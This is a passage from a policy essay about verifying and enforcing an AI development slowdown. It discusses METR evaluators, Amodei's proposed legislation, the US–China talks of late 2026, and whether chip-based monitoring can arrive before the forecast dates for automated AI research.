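American companies already have a rough form of verification. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both adopted the same waiting period and gave METR enough access, METR could tell each company whether the other was complying. METR's staff might miss a small violation, but a company would struggle to hide a large research project from staff working in its offices, especially if its own employees could talk to them safely.

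Enforcement is a bigger problem. A company that ended its waiting period early would lose some reputation and perhaps some staff, but it might accept those losses to get ahead. Companies may also not be free to make a binding deal. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He is probably referring to competition law, because an agreement between rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like a cartel.

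In November Amodei therefore outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements: risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, safety tests that the government can use to block a model, embedded evaluators, the 60- to 90-day wait, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly.

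Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but worries that it is too weak, because a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He complains that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for a Californian law and another for its own use. Congress would also have to pass the bill. Punto Informatico thinks its chances may improve with a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

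The immediate obstacle to an agreement between Washington and Beijing is that neither will accept the other's terms. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from governing the technology. The charge is partly accurate, since he does want to pair a slowdown with measures that keep China behind. Better inspection would not make such a deal attractive to China. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins points to a different difficulty, because in the earlier calculation about inspections, a government that valued a secret lead highly enough would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

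The autumn meetings did little to change this. Before leaving for China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington tightened its technology export controls and while China was threatening to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to keep AI always under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a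 IA* adds that details of the incident channel agreed two months earlier were still to come.

Trump and Xi did agree on one principle. Bessent said on November 20 that both leaders believed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Verification may be the harder problem here. From outside, a weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the requirement with a software update. If removing it gives armies an advantage, each leader could sincerely support the principle and still suspect the other of breaking it.

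The obstacles can also be hard to tell apart, because a leader who expects a rival to cheat has little reason to explore a deal and may simply look unwilling. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Reliable verification would weaken the first reason but not the other two. Asking Trump and Xi the same question would reveal more about what verification could achieve than further general statements of support for safety.

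### Whether the tools will arrive in time

Ansari estimated that monitoring features built into chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. By this estimate, if chip companies began in January 2027, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. How useful they would be by then depends on when AI can do AI research by itself, and forecasts of that date differ by decades.

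OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent, The Decoder reported in May 2026. In July, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a record of accurate predictions, assuming it arrives before 2100.

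| Forecast | Date | When chip-based monitoring would be in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | About 4 to 7 years too late |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | Between a few months early and 2 years late |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 2047 | At least 12 years early |
| Experts, AGI | 2050 | At least 15 years early |

The dates refer to different events. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI research is only one of those occupations, so AI could automate it years before meeting the definition. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

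There are also reasons to doubt the early dates. A company can set a target without predicting that it will meet it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when people think their technology is about to transform the world. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a self-improvement "hype train". But preparing too early would do little harm compared with having no way to check an agreement in 2028.

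A slowdown could provide some of the missing time. If automated research would otherwise arrive in March 2028, the two extra years that Amodei hopes for would delay it until March 2030, still more than two years before the earliest date for the chips. Closing the whole gap would take a slowdown of over four years. Rivals would be reluctant to accept that without verification, which the slowdown was meant to give them time to build.

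Devices outside the chips, such as power sensors and network taps, might avoid that circularity, but engineers would have only about 15 months before March 2028 to turn designs and single-chip experiments into equipment that two hostile governments trust. Evaluators, whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies are already available.

The forecasts for later years are less reassuring than they look in the table. If the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, monitoring that works in 2035 may no longer be enough in 2047.

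### What has to hold in the meantime

One way to read this timetable is that ordinary institutions will have to check competition for several years, perhaps for all the years that matter most. On this view, the urgent task is to strengthen them by adding evaluators whom the companies don't choose, protection for staff who talk to evaluators, and a regulator that can stop a training run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules may be a good place to start, although the group's detailed plan had put international coordination first. American courts can enforce rules on American companies without waiting for China. The length of a domestic slowdown would still depend on the size of America's lead and how much of it Americans are willing to give up.

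Institutions may also be too slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. People who share that worry may conclude that a rule should be hard to reverse, because there won't be time to pass it again. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, though a later Congress could repeal the ban if it were an ordinary law.

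The other reading is that it is too early to make any of these arrangements permanent, because nobody has enough experience with them to know which should last. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he thinks one makes sense now. The evaluators' role has changed even faster. A pledge in September became a six-person team in October and part of a proposed law in November, and people are still arguing about what the evaluators may read and publish.

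Supporters of entrenchment can reply that learning from experience may take too long. If whoever automates AI research in 2028 gains a lasting advantage, there may be nobody able to enforce a rule that comes up for renewal in 2030. That is a good reason to act before 2028, but a permanent rule would need to bind China and the United States as well as their companies. Both governments would have to commit to more than they would under a temporary limit, and in 2026 they did not agree even to a temporary one.
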